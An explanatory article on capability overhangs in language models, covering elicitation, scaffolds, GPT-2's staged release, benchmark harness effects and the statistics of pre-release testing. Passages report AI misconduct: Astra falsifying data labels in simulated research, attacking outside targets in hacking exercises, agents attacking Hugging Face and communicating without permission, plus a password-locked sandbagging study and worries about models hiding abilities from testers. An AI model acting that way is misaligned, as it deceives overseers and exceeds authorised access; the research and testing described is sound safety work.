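# Capability overhangs and the case for public deployment as a way to discover what AI systems can do

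## What a capability overhang is, and the argument for early release

A capability overhang is the set of abilities that a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model has but that nobody has yet discovered or demonstrated. The term is used mostly for large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, which learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text and turn out to be able to do much else. In March 2023, the week OpenAI announced its model GPT-4, Jack Clark (2023) wrote in issue 321 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface". He expected people to discover it collectively over the coming years, and called the uses visible at launch the "comparatively dumb ones". Clark had worked at OpenAI and had since co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. He also concluded that,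 for the same reason, nobody knew the full extent of the possible misuses.

His two conclusions support different policies. If nobody knows what a model can do, developers could let many people use it early, so that its abilities are discovered gradually and society has time to adjust. They could also withhold the model until they understand it better. Researchers and companies have argued over these options since at least 2019.

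### How a trained model can have unknown abilities

Programmers write what ordinary software does, but nobody writes a language model's abilities. The developer chooses an objective (predict the next word), and training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's predictions improve. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that developers grow these models more than they build them.

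Developers can accurately forecast a model's loss, the average error of its predictions. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) explains that the loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters, while particular skills can appear abruptly. Performance on one task can change quickly while the loss hardly moves, because any single task is a tiny part of everything a model might write. The paper's clearest example is arithmetic in GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for a version with 13 billion and 80% for the full model with 175 billion. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), Samuel Bowman writes more generally that when a model consistently fails at a task,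 a new one trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale will often do it well.

An ability that is hard to predict before training can still be easy to test afterwards. Anyone can give the finished model a page of sums and count the right answers. But the ignorance Clark described has a further cause. A language model accepts any text as input, so the list of possible tests is endless, and an ability appears only when someone's input happens to call for it. Ganguli and colleagues say that creators and users may be unaware of most of a model's abilities even after training. One of their examples is AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. With the right inputs, players could get the game to discuss any topic, because adapting GPT-3 had not removed its other abilities. In another example, the researchers asked language models to predict whether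 criminal defendants would reoffend, using a dataset of more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county. They think no one should use a language model for this, and they chose it to show that a model can develop a harmful ability without anyone looking for it.

GPT-3 is also the standard example of capabilities being discovered late. Its paper appeared in May 2020 to little enthusiasm. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the consensus was that OpenAI had trained a model more than 100 times larger than its predecessor for moderate gains on benchmarks. OpenAI staff had already found abilities they had not anticipated, such as Italian and programming in Python; Amodei recalled in a16z's *Improving AI* that the Python especially surprised him. After the release, they learned from a user's tweet that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. *Emergent capabilities of large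 foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes Amodei's conclusion that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" before it discovers some of what a model can do. Another discovery came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, this time from published research rather than a user's post. Researchers found that the model often did better, sometimes much better, when asked to write out its reasoning step by step before answering, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, a research note on the technique, treats the delay as a sign that reliable evaluation before release may be impossible.

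Chain-of-thought prompting is a form of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability. Other forms include better prompts, more computing time for each answer, access to tools, and further training on examples of the task (fine-tuning). Developers can also build a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can carry out a long task instead of answering once. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test recorded and the best anyone can get from the same model. How much elicitation one allows affects what counts as a hidden ability. It is natural to say that a model could do a task all along if adding one sentence to the prompt produces the result, but much less natural if it took months of fine-tuning on new data, and there is no sharp boundary between the two cases.

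### Four senses of "overhang"

Clark (2022) had already written of a "Capability Overhang problem" before GPT-4, in *Import AI 310*, when he discussed a list of 137 abilities that had appeared in language models as they grew, including arithmetic, word unscrambling and Swahili proverbs. He pointed out that people knew of these abilities only because someone had built a dataset and tested for each one. He asked about the abilities nobody had thought to test for, and called the existing techniques for exploring models "very juvenile".

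The word "overhang" is older than that and first referred to computers. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses it for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is developed, so the first such system could quickly be copied many times. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, emphasises new algorithms that use existing machines far more efficiently than the old ones did. A related version, the compute overhang, is available computing power that current training runs do not yet use, so that progress could jump when they do. Shortly after GPT-3, the essay *Are we in an AI overhang?* argued that companies could already build systems orders of magnitude more powerful but had not because no one had realised it was possible. It warned that GPT-3 could trigger projects 100 times larger within months. A sceptical comment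 in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued that people had probably used up such overhangs already and that they were one-off events in any case.

A capability overhang concerns a model that already exists, while a compute overhang concerns models that nobody has trained. People picture both as a reserve that builds up unnoticed and is then released all at once, and much of the worry about withheld models draws on that picture.

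The adoption gap, by contrast, is the difference between what known AI abilities allow and what people use them for. OpenAI has called this a "capability overhang" since late 2025, which can cause confusion. ChatGPT is an example of this gap closing. When OpenAI released it to the public in November 2022, the underlying model was a development of GPT-3, and much of what it could do had been available for some time to software developers who paid for access and were patient with the prompts. ChatGPT changed the interface, and within days people who had never learned to program were using it to write usable spreadsheet macros. Researchers already knew that such models could write code, so closing the gap took a convenient product and public attention, but very little discovery.

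The last of the four is the internal-public gap, the difference in ability between the best model a developer uses internally and the best one available to the public. For three months in 2019, OpenAI's staff could use a language model with 1.5 billion parameters while everyone else had a version with 124 million. Insiders may know what the stronger model can do, but the public doesn't know and can't find out by trying it.

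The argument for early release is about undiscovered abilities. The internal-public gap matters because if only insiders can use a model, only they can find its hidden abilities. Adoption matters indirectly, since people who use a model for more things will discover more of what it can do. Compute overhang is not directly part of the argument, although a striking public release may lead other companies to use computing power they had left idle, which opponents of release count among its drawbacks.

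### Degrees of access

"Release" covers several arrangements. In public deployment, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, normally through the developer's own servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the model's behaviour and switch it off if necessary. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters for download and cannot monitor or recall the copies. With partial access, vetted partners may get the model first, or the public may get a version with some abilities blocked, an arrangement that developers used for several of their strongest models in 2026. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, including for AI research, whether or not it is later released.

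Before releasing a model, developers usually have it red-teamed, which means that selected testers try to elicit dangerous abilities or failures. The public may look for the same things, but red-teamers and the public differ in number, motive and what they are allowed to do with the model. Testers who can fine-tune the model can examine it more deeply than customers using a chat window, but a million customers will type things that no tester thought of.

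### The staged release of GPT-2

The first big public dispute over withholding a language model began in February 2019 with GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but published only the weights of the smallest. The full model wrote fairly coherent prose, which was new at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse.

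Withholding GPT-2 broke with custom in AI research. Toby Shevlane's dissertation *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes a field that expects researchers to publish their software promptly along with their papers. He writes that AI systems therefore travel the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because they are treated as scientific objects first and possibly hazardous machines second. The attempts he studied to change this, including the withholding of GPT-2, met resistance and had some minor successes.

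OpenAI planned to release the larger versions one at a time and learn between releases. In May 2019 it released the 355-million-parameter model with a dataset of outputs from all four sizes, so that people and automatic classifiers could learn to detect machine-written text and researchers could look for biases. The 774-million-parameter version followed in August with a first report on the project. The full model came out in November, nine months after the first version and about twelve times its size.

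By then others had been working on copies. Shevlane describes an undergraduate who reproduced GPT-2, a separate group that trained a model of the same type specifically to generate fake news, an offer of free computing power for replication attempts, and an eventual replication. He observes that staged release depends on coordination, because a developer can set the pace of release only while others also hold back. OpenAI said in November that it had so far seen no strong evidence of the feared misuse.

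People have drawn opposite lessons from that result. The danger may never have been large, in which case the delay held up researchers' access by nine months for nothing. Or the delay may have given people time to build detectors and get used to fluent machine prose. The evidence fits both readings because there was no immediate release to compare against. The method also relies on studying a small model to judge a larger one, which assumes that the two differ only in degree. Ganguli and colleagues warn that harms studied in smaller models may not accurately reflect what happens in larger ones, and GPT-3's arithmetic scores show how badly such an inference can fail.

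The term "staged release" has since come to be used more loosely. Most leading developers no longer publish the weights of their best models, and the term now tends to mean giving the same model to a small group first and to everyone later. This avoids having to infer a large model's capabilities from a smaller one's, but fewer people examine the model during the first stage.

The GPT-2 paper urged governments to monitor the spread and social impact of AI systematically and to measure the progress of its abilities. The software developer Simon Willison noted in June 2024 that Clark still stood by this recommendation while warning that governments rarely give back powers once they have them. The recommendation is relevant to early release because any policy of learning from release needs someone responsible for doing the learning.

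### The release argument in five premises

Advocates of early release seldom set their case out in full. Put explicitly, it runs as follows:

1. When a developer could release a model, the model has abilities that the developer does not know about.
2. Many and varied users find those abilities sooner than a limited group of testers does.
3. What the users find reaches people who can act on it, such as the developer, other companies, researchers and governments.
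4. Society adapts more easily to several small steps in ability than to one large step.
5. The harm that comes from discovering an ability early, through public use, is smaller than the harm that comes from discovering it late.
6. Therefore developers should release their models early and widely.

Together, the first two premises imply that public use brings knowledge, which could be true even if the knowledge helped nobody. The claim about people who can act explains why the knowledge is useful, since defences don't improve when only a few criminals have noticed an ability. The preference for small steps is a claim about institutions and habits. It underlies OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, under which the company releases successive models in moderate steps and learns from the use of each. Premise 5 compares the harms of early and late discovery, and it assumes that the ability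 will surface sooner or later whatever the developer does. GPT-2 fits that assumption, since others replicated the model. If a developer could lock a model away for good, and no one else could build its equal, there might be no late discovery to compare with the early one.

Most opponents of early release grant that models have unknown abilities, and this is one of their reasons for caution. Ganguli and colleagues raise the point mainly as a warning that developers may deploy systems without knowing how they will behave. Some opponents question how large the overhang still is. A commenter on the essay *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that it has shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers, to bring out most of the abilities that are easy to reach. The commenter allows for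 exceptions in messy real-world tasks where success is hard to check. If that guess is right, early release would reveal less now than it would have in 2023.

A different objection is that users may not be quicker than testers. A small team with deep access, good scaffolds and permission to fine-tune might find more than a crowd of casual users, most of whom want help with everyday tasks such as writing an email. On this view, the famous late discoveries came late because too little effort went into looking for them. Asking a model to reason step by step is an obvious way to try to get it to solve mathematics problems, and laboratories would have discovered that it works without the public.

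Others deny that findings reach the right people. Users who discover that a model writes good websites have good reason to boast about it, but anyone who finds that it helps with fraud would want to keep that quiet. Even with public use, harmful abilities could therefore remain known only to the people who want to use them.

The objection to preferring small steps is that a small gain in ability can have large consequences. A model slightly better than the last at planning an attack could be the first one able to carry it through, so even a series of small releases could bring a sudden increase in harm. This also affects the comparison of harms, where the most direct argument for holding back is that some harms are irreversible. Releasing open weights is irreversible too, so a developer that learns of a dangerous ability from the news can do nothing about the copies. An impressive release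 may also prompt the larger training projects that the compute-overhang essay predicted after GPT-3, so that the next model, whose abilities are also unknown, arrives sooner.

Rejecting a premise of the argument for release does not show that withholding a model is better. A developer that withholds a model to study it also assumes that its testers will find the capabilities that matter, that it will tell the people who need to know, that nobody will steal or replicate the model in the meantime, and that someone will use the extra time to prepare.

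## How abilities stay hidden in a trained model

A tester learns more from a language model's success than from its failure. If a model translates a French contract well, and had not memorised the translation, it can translate French contracts. If it produces nonsense, the tester knows only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that much computing time, since another wording might have worked.

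In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under at least one "reasonable" prompt, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. Asking the model to answer as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. A capability stays hidden from anyone who does not know a prompt that works, so an auditor may miss an ability that a hobbyist uses every day. Testers can prove that a model has an ability with one good prompt, but they cannot prove that it lacks one because they cannot rule out every reasonable prompt.

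Seemingly irrelevant details in a prompt can change how well a model answers. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model trained on human text learns what kind of answer usually follows a question, and that may be worse than the best answer it could give. Faulty scoring can also hide an ability. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, tested two commercial coding agents and looked into runs that had gone surprisingly badly. It found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks.

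### Getting more from a finished model

Prompting changes only the text the model reads, so anyone with a chat window can try it. A user can put a few solved examples before the question (few-shot prompting) or ask the model to reason step by step. Writing out the steps helps because a model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, and a problem whose steps depend on each other may need more. The written steps give the model extra calculation and let it store intermediate results.

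Tools and scaffolds change what the model can do between outputs. In the simplest scaffold, called ReAct, a program sends the model the task, carries out the action the model requests (such as a web search or a few lines of code), adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. More elaborate scaffolds use one copy of the model to plan, another to act and a third to judge the work. Anyone who can program and pay for access can build a scaffold, and many users of released models have done so.

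*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how much the choice of scaffold matters. Starace ran five models on 139 questions from GAIA, which tests whether a general assistant can browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. Each model was tested with three scaffolds: ReAct; a team of planner, actor and rater; and a version that writes a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points.

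Starace preregistered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Results from Anthropic's models gave this some support on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest of the three, gained the most from a structured scaffold. The team of planner, actor and rater helped Anthropic's models on the harder questions but not Google's or OpenAI's, so testers cannot use one scaffold for every test. Two features of the experiment may have enlarged the differences. ReAct had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, and Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, which probably made an external planning step more useful.

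Adding parts to a scaffold does not always help. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, cites an experiment that measured the components separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points and tools added 3.3, while a new system prompt (the model's standing instructions) lowered the score by 2.3 when used alone.

A scaffold can also supply part of the ability itself. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other models automatically built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that averaged 48.8% on four benchmarks without one. With the best of these scaffolds, it outscored the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four. On one benchmark the small model reached 100%, but there the builder had found a shortcut in the questions that it could write into the scaffold as fixed program steps. That is closer to supplying an ability than to drawing out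 one the model already had. The combined system could do the task, which is what matters if the task is dangerous, but its score exaggerates what was hidden in the model.

A third approach is to use more computing time on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Customers can do this within their budget and the developer's limits. It may achieve little if the model is stuck. When METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's allowance from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), its preliminary estimate of the model's ability barely changed.

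Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer can do it, as can anyone who has downloaded open weights, and customers can if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. An outside tester with only ordinary access cannot. A short run on a few examples mostly changes which existing abilities the model uses, while a long run on new material can teach it new ones. Prompt-based tests are therefore especially weak evidence of what people can do with an open-weight model, because they are free to retrain it.

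### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would have produced the same result:

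1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of computation *C*, and measure its performance *p*.
2. Apply the technique to a model trained with the same *C*, and measure the new performance *p\**.
3. Estimate the amount of computation *C′* that a model without the technique would need to reach *p\**.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

Their example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. The model's original training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. With its tools, it beat GPT-3, whose training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. A model without tools would therefore have needed more computation than GPT-3 to match it, so the gain is greater than 3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 1.5 × 10²², or about 20. The fine-tuning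 took around 0.1% as much computation as the original training. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though it had a translation tool, so the gain there was about 1.

The method gives similar figures for prompting. On two sets of mathematics word problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model more than enlarging it to 540 billion parameters did. Google trained both versions on the same amount of text, so training computation rose in proportion to size, and the prompting was worth about a 9-fold increase in it (540 ÷ 62). The technique needed no training, though each answer took up to ten times as much computation. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and having a second model choose among them was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training computation, but each answer took 200 times as much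 computation.

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. They concluded that many people who cannot afford to train a leading model could still make one considerably more capable after its release. A developer that tests a model before release therefore has to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, in which the developer takes precautions at a level of ability below the one it considers dangerous.

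The individual figures are rough, and the survey reports little confidence in any one of them. It drew on other people's experiments and sometimes compared models from different families, as with Toolformer and GPT-3. The measure also cannot describe a scaffold that lets a model do something it could not do before, such as play Minecraft or plan and run a chemistry experiment, because there is no starting performance to compare. The survey found smaller gains when it repeated the chain-of-thought calculation with newer models.

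### Models with a known hidden ability

Testers of an ordinary model don't know how much of its ability they have failed to find. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password, and could check how close each method came because they knew the model's score with the password. The main experiments covered writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code.

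When the researchers fine-tuned a model on good demonstrations, one was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter gives the model little to learn from. A model trained on a few good demonstrations in one subject also began to answer well in other subjects, even when the researchers had used a different password for each.

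The method failed in some cases that matter for testing more capable models. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, however many demonstrations it received. It also fell short at explaining code errors, even with reference answers as demonstrations, probably because it could not imitate their style well. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the coding ability but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

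An ability that is hidden naturally may be harder to recover than one locked behind a password. The researchers also trained the locked models to do the relevant tasks well whenever the password appeared, and a password is a simple rule for a model to learn. When they instead locked very small models from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. The researchers also knew which abilities to look for. Fine-tuning is an efficient way to find out whether a model can do a particular task, but someone has to think of the task first.

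### GPT-6 Astra and two harnesses

The clearest recent measurement of an elicitation gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the organisation that runs the benchmark when OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, gives Astra's scores with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

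| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and makes each model keep its own notes on the game. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and to condense long conversations.

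OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained two months earlier why this matters. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did badly on the games although it could solve open problems in mathematics. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra later showed an improvement too.

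The Astra results show that a careful test, run by experts on the right model, can miss a large part of its ability. Astra did better with reasoning off in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness, and its best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A tester who saw only the standard scores might reasonably have concluded that Astra needed more thinking time to score higher.

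But the 37-point difference does not measure a capability overhang in the sense of an ability unknown to everyone. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use, and that OpenAI already uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. People using those products would have had the better memory without knowing about the benchmark. Nor does the difference measure progress from one model to the next. Many reports, including an earlier one from TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is with Astra's score on that harness, 62.7%.

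The standard harness score is also valid for its purpose. ARC Prize wants to compare models given the same minimal support, and it thinks a future system with general human-like intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Someone assessing what a model could do in the hands of a capable user needs the higher score, from the adapter. Neither score can be used to estimate the elicitation gap in other work, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the adapter score had almost reached the maximum.

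Claude Opus 5 gives a less controlled example. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records a score of 30.2% in July, at only one effort level because testing time was short. In August the chip company NVIDIA reported 100% on the public games with the same model in its own agent system, which has a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. NVIDIA acknowledges that the comparison is loose, since the effort setting and other parts of the set-up differed and it did not run the benchmark's non-public games. Still, a company that had not trained the model got far better results from it on these games than the official test had suggested.

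### The picture in academic journals

Doctors, lawyers and officials who want to know what AI can do may read academic studies, but these often test weaker models than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Where possible, it compared the best model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year.

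The main figure for the "publication elicitation gap" reflects which models researchers chose more than how well they prompted them. The evidence on elicitation itself concerns what the papers disclose. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles about models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on or off. Readers of the others cannot tell whether a failure came from the model or from the reasoning setting. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

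The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers included the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for most of the others. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. Researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so neither figure can replace the other. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so it is unknown how many of the reported failures would disappear with a stronger model or better elicitation. Their audit does show how an ability can be familiar to users and still missing from the research that professionals consult.

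### Is the overhang growing?

A 2025 essay on LessWrong argued that companies are building up an overhang by racing, because they have to choose between studying the models they have and training new ones, and they mostly choose to train. Work on getting more out of models also concentrates on the newest, so older ones fall out of use only partly explored. The essay contrasts this with a hypothetical company that starts on its next model only after getting everything it can from the last. The main problem it raises concerns safety rules that take effect when tests find a dangerous ability. If tests lag behind what a model can do, such a rule may take effect long after the model becomes dangerous.

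One commenter thought that reinforcement learning had kept the overhang level or reduced it since GPT-4, except on messy real-world tasks, where success is hard to check. Even there, the commenter argued, testers can roughly limit what a model might be able to do by assuming that it could do about as well as it does on the tasks it trained for. Spending far more computation on each answer might give a model abilities otherwise expected in 6 to 12 months, but the cost would make this mostly impractical. Another commenter thought that people improving scaffolds for coding tests would usually have gained more by waiting six months for a better model.

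Coding results mostly support the commenters. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair. GPT-4o, from 2024, solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of them depending on the harness. For recent Claude and Gemini models, scores differed by about 2 to 4 points between an open-source harness and the developer's own. METR compared its simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the commercial agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. However, the commercial agents are designed for people who check in on the work, and the models in METR's test worked alone.

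Part of the apparent shrinkage in the coding gap between harnesses comes from higher scores, which leave less room for improvement. With GPT-4o, the better harness eliminated about a fifth of the failures left by the worse one. With Opus 4.5, the harnesses scored 77.6% and 80.9%, so the better one eliminated about a seventh, and with Gemini 3 Pro it eliminated about a thirteenth. The gap has narrowed on this measure too, but less than it has in percentage points.

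Harnesses still make a large difference outside coding. Neither GAIA nor ARC-AGI-3 is messy in the commenter's sense, since a program can score both, so the difficulty of checking success does not explain why the models did so much worse with some harnesses. A better explanation is that reinforcement learning brings out an ability under the conditions of training, and different conditions can hide it again. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning, and Sol struggled when the harness threw it away. If this is right, the commenter's exception should extend to any task set up in a way the model is not used to. Messy office work may well qualify, but these benchmarks do not measure the gap there, because they include only tasks that a program can score.

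The essay's claim about older models is harder to test. One commenter suggested asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones with the best possible elicitation. For coding, it seems they could not, although elicitation helped a great deal. Starace cites a forecasting study in which better elicitation raised the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, from 33% to 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 76.8% with a minimal scaffold. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, by contrast, Opus 5 in NVIDIA's system had a perfect score before Astra came out, though Opus 5 was only weeks older.

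None of this establishes that the overhang is growing. The gains from chain-of-thought prompting had already shrunk by 2023, and the gap between coding harnesses has narrowed since. Starace's experiment measured the gap on GAIA only once. The gap has been measured twice on ARC-AGI-3, where keeping the reasoning and condensing the history added 25 points to Sol's score in July and 37 to Astra's in September. But Sol gained more in proportion, and the two results come from different sets of games, so they do not establish a trend. The yearly increase that Gringras and Salahshoor found concerns the models that academics choose, so it cannot support the essay either. The essay's claim that tests understate what models can do is better supported. When pressed, its author said that this was the main point and that the overhang had grown in some respects and shrunk in others. Any measurement of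 the gap also compares two known methods, so it misses abilities that neither brings out.

Another participant in the discussion gave a reason to expect growth later. Current elicitation methods would probably fail on a sufficiently advanced system, and they might gradually get worse before then without any clear sign that a model was holding back. Experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues suggest how this could happen, because fine-tuning fell short when the demonstrations were weaker than the hidden ability. Once a model surpasses the people who write its demonstrations, all their demonstrations will be weaker than what it can do.

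## Why tests before release miss things that mass use finds

Better elicitation makes testers more likely to see an ability, but only on the tasks they choose to test. The possible inputs are endless, and the public tries far more of them than testers do, of more kinds, and under conditions that testers only approximate. Testers do have some advantages, which developers now spend heavily to extend.

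### The effect of volume

Suppose a model does something unexpected once in every million queries, and its developer runs 10,000 test queries before release. The tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the behaviour even once. If the public then sends the model 100 million queries a day, the behaviour will occur about 100 times a day.

The developer would need about 3 million test queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The public sends that many in 43 minutes. These figures are round, but the difference in scale is realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models handle billions a day.

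However, a behaviour can occur in public use without the developer finding out. Testers read or score every output, but nobody reads 100 million conversations a day. If one in a thousand of the people who encounter the behaviour recognises it as unusual and tells someone, the developer gets one report every ten days. If the behaviour looks like an ordinary answer, the developer may get none.

"Once in a million queries" can also describe two different situations. Every query might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, or one query in a million might be of a kind that produces it every time. A developer can find the first sort of behaviour by running a handful of prompts over and over, but repetition doesn't help with the second, which requires a prompt of the right kind. Hidden abilities are often closer to the second. For example, once researchers thought of asking models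 to reason step by step, the request worked repeatedly.

### What a clean test result allows

Developers do not know the true rate in advance. What they usually have is a test in which nothing happened, and they want to know how common the behaviour could still be. If the true rate is *p* and the queries are independent, the chance of *n* queries without a single case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

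(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If *n* trials produce no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. With 10,000 queries and no cases, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a system that passed this test could still produce as many as 30,000 cases a day at 100 million queries a day.

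Recent test results include zeros of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo then ran the task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700, for the rate under those prompts. The rate without the explanation was 0.17%, so the explanation almost certainly lowered it.

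But the bound applies only to that task with that explanation. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Two tests of Astra in hacking exercises show how much its behaviour depends on the setting. OpenAI gave the model extremely difficult hacking problems and planted easier, unauthorised targets nearby. Astra never attacked them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for a similar fault in simulated exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the count fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour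 on real systems could differ. Even so, OpenAI's test alone would have given no reason to expect the rate of attacks that AISI first found.

### Variety, and estimating what nobody has seen

Testers look for behavior they have thought of, often because it has already happened. OpenAI wrote its test with the planted targets after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting problems from the same benchmark. It is also developing tests of whether agents contact one another without permission. None of the published measurements covers agents working for the same user in the same Codex session, although staff had noticed such agents communicating.

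Users bring tasks, expertise and data that testers often lack. A property lawyer with a box of badly scanned leases will ask questions that are unlikely to appear in a test set, and can tell whether the answers are right. Judging the answers matters as much as asking the questions, because a tester who doesn't know the field may not be able to tell a remarkable answer from a merely plausible one.

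During their wartime codebreaking, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how much a search has missed, and Good published it in 1953. To apply it to a language model, a tester sorts *n* queries by the kind of ability each one showed and counts the kinds that appeared exactly once. If that count is *f*₁, the chance that the next query will show a kind not yet seen is approximately *f*₁/*n*.

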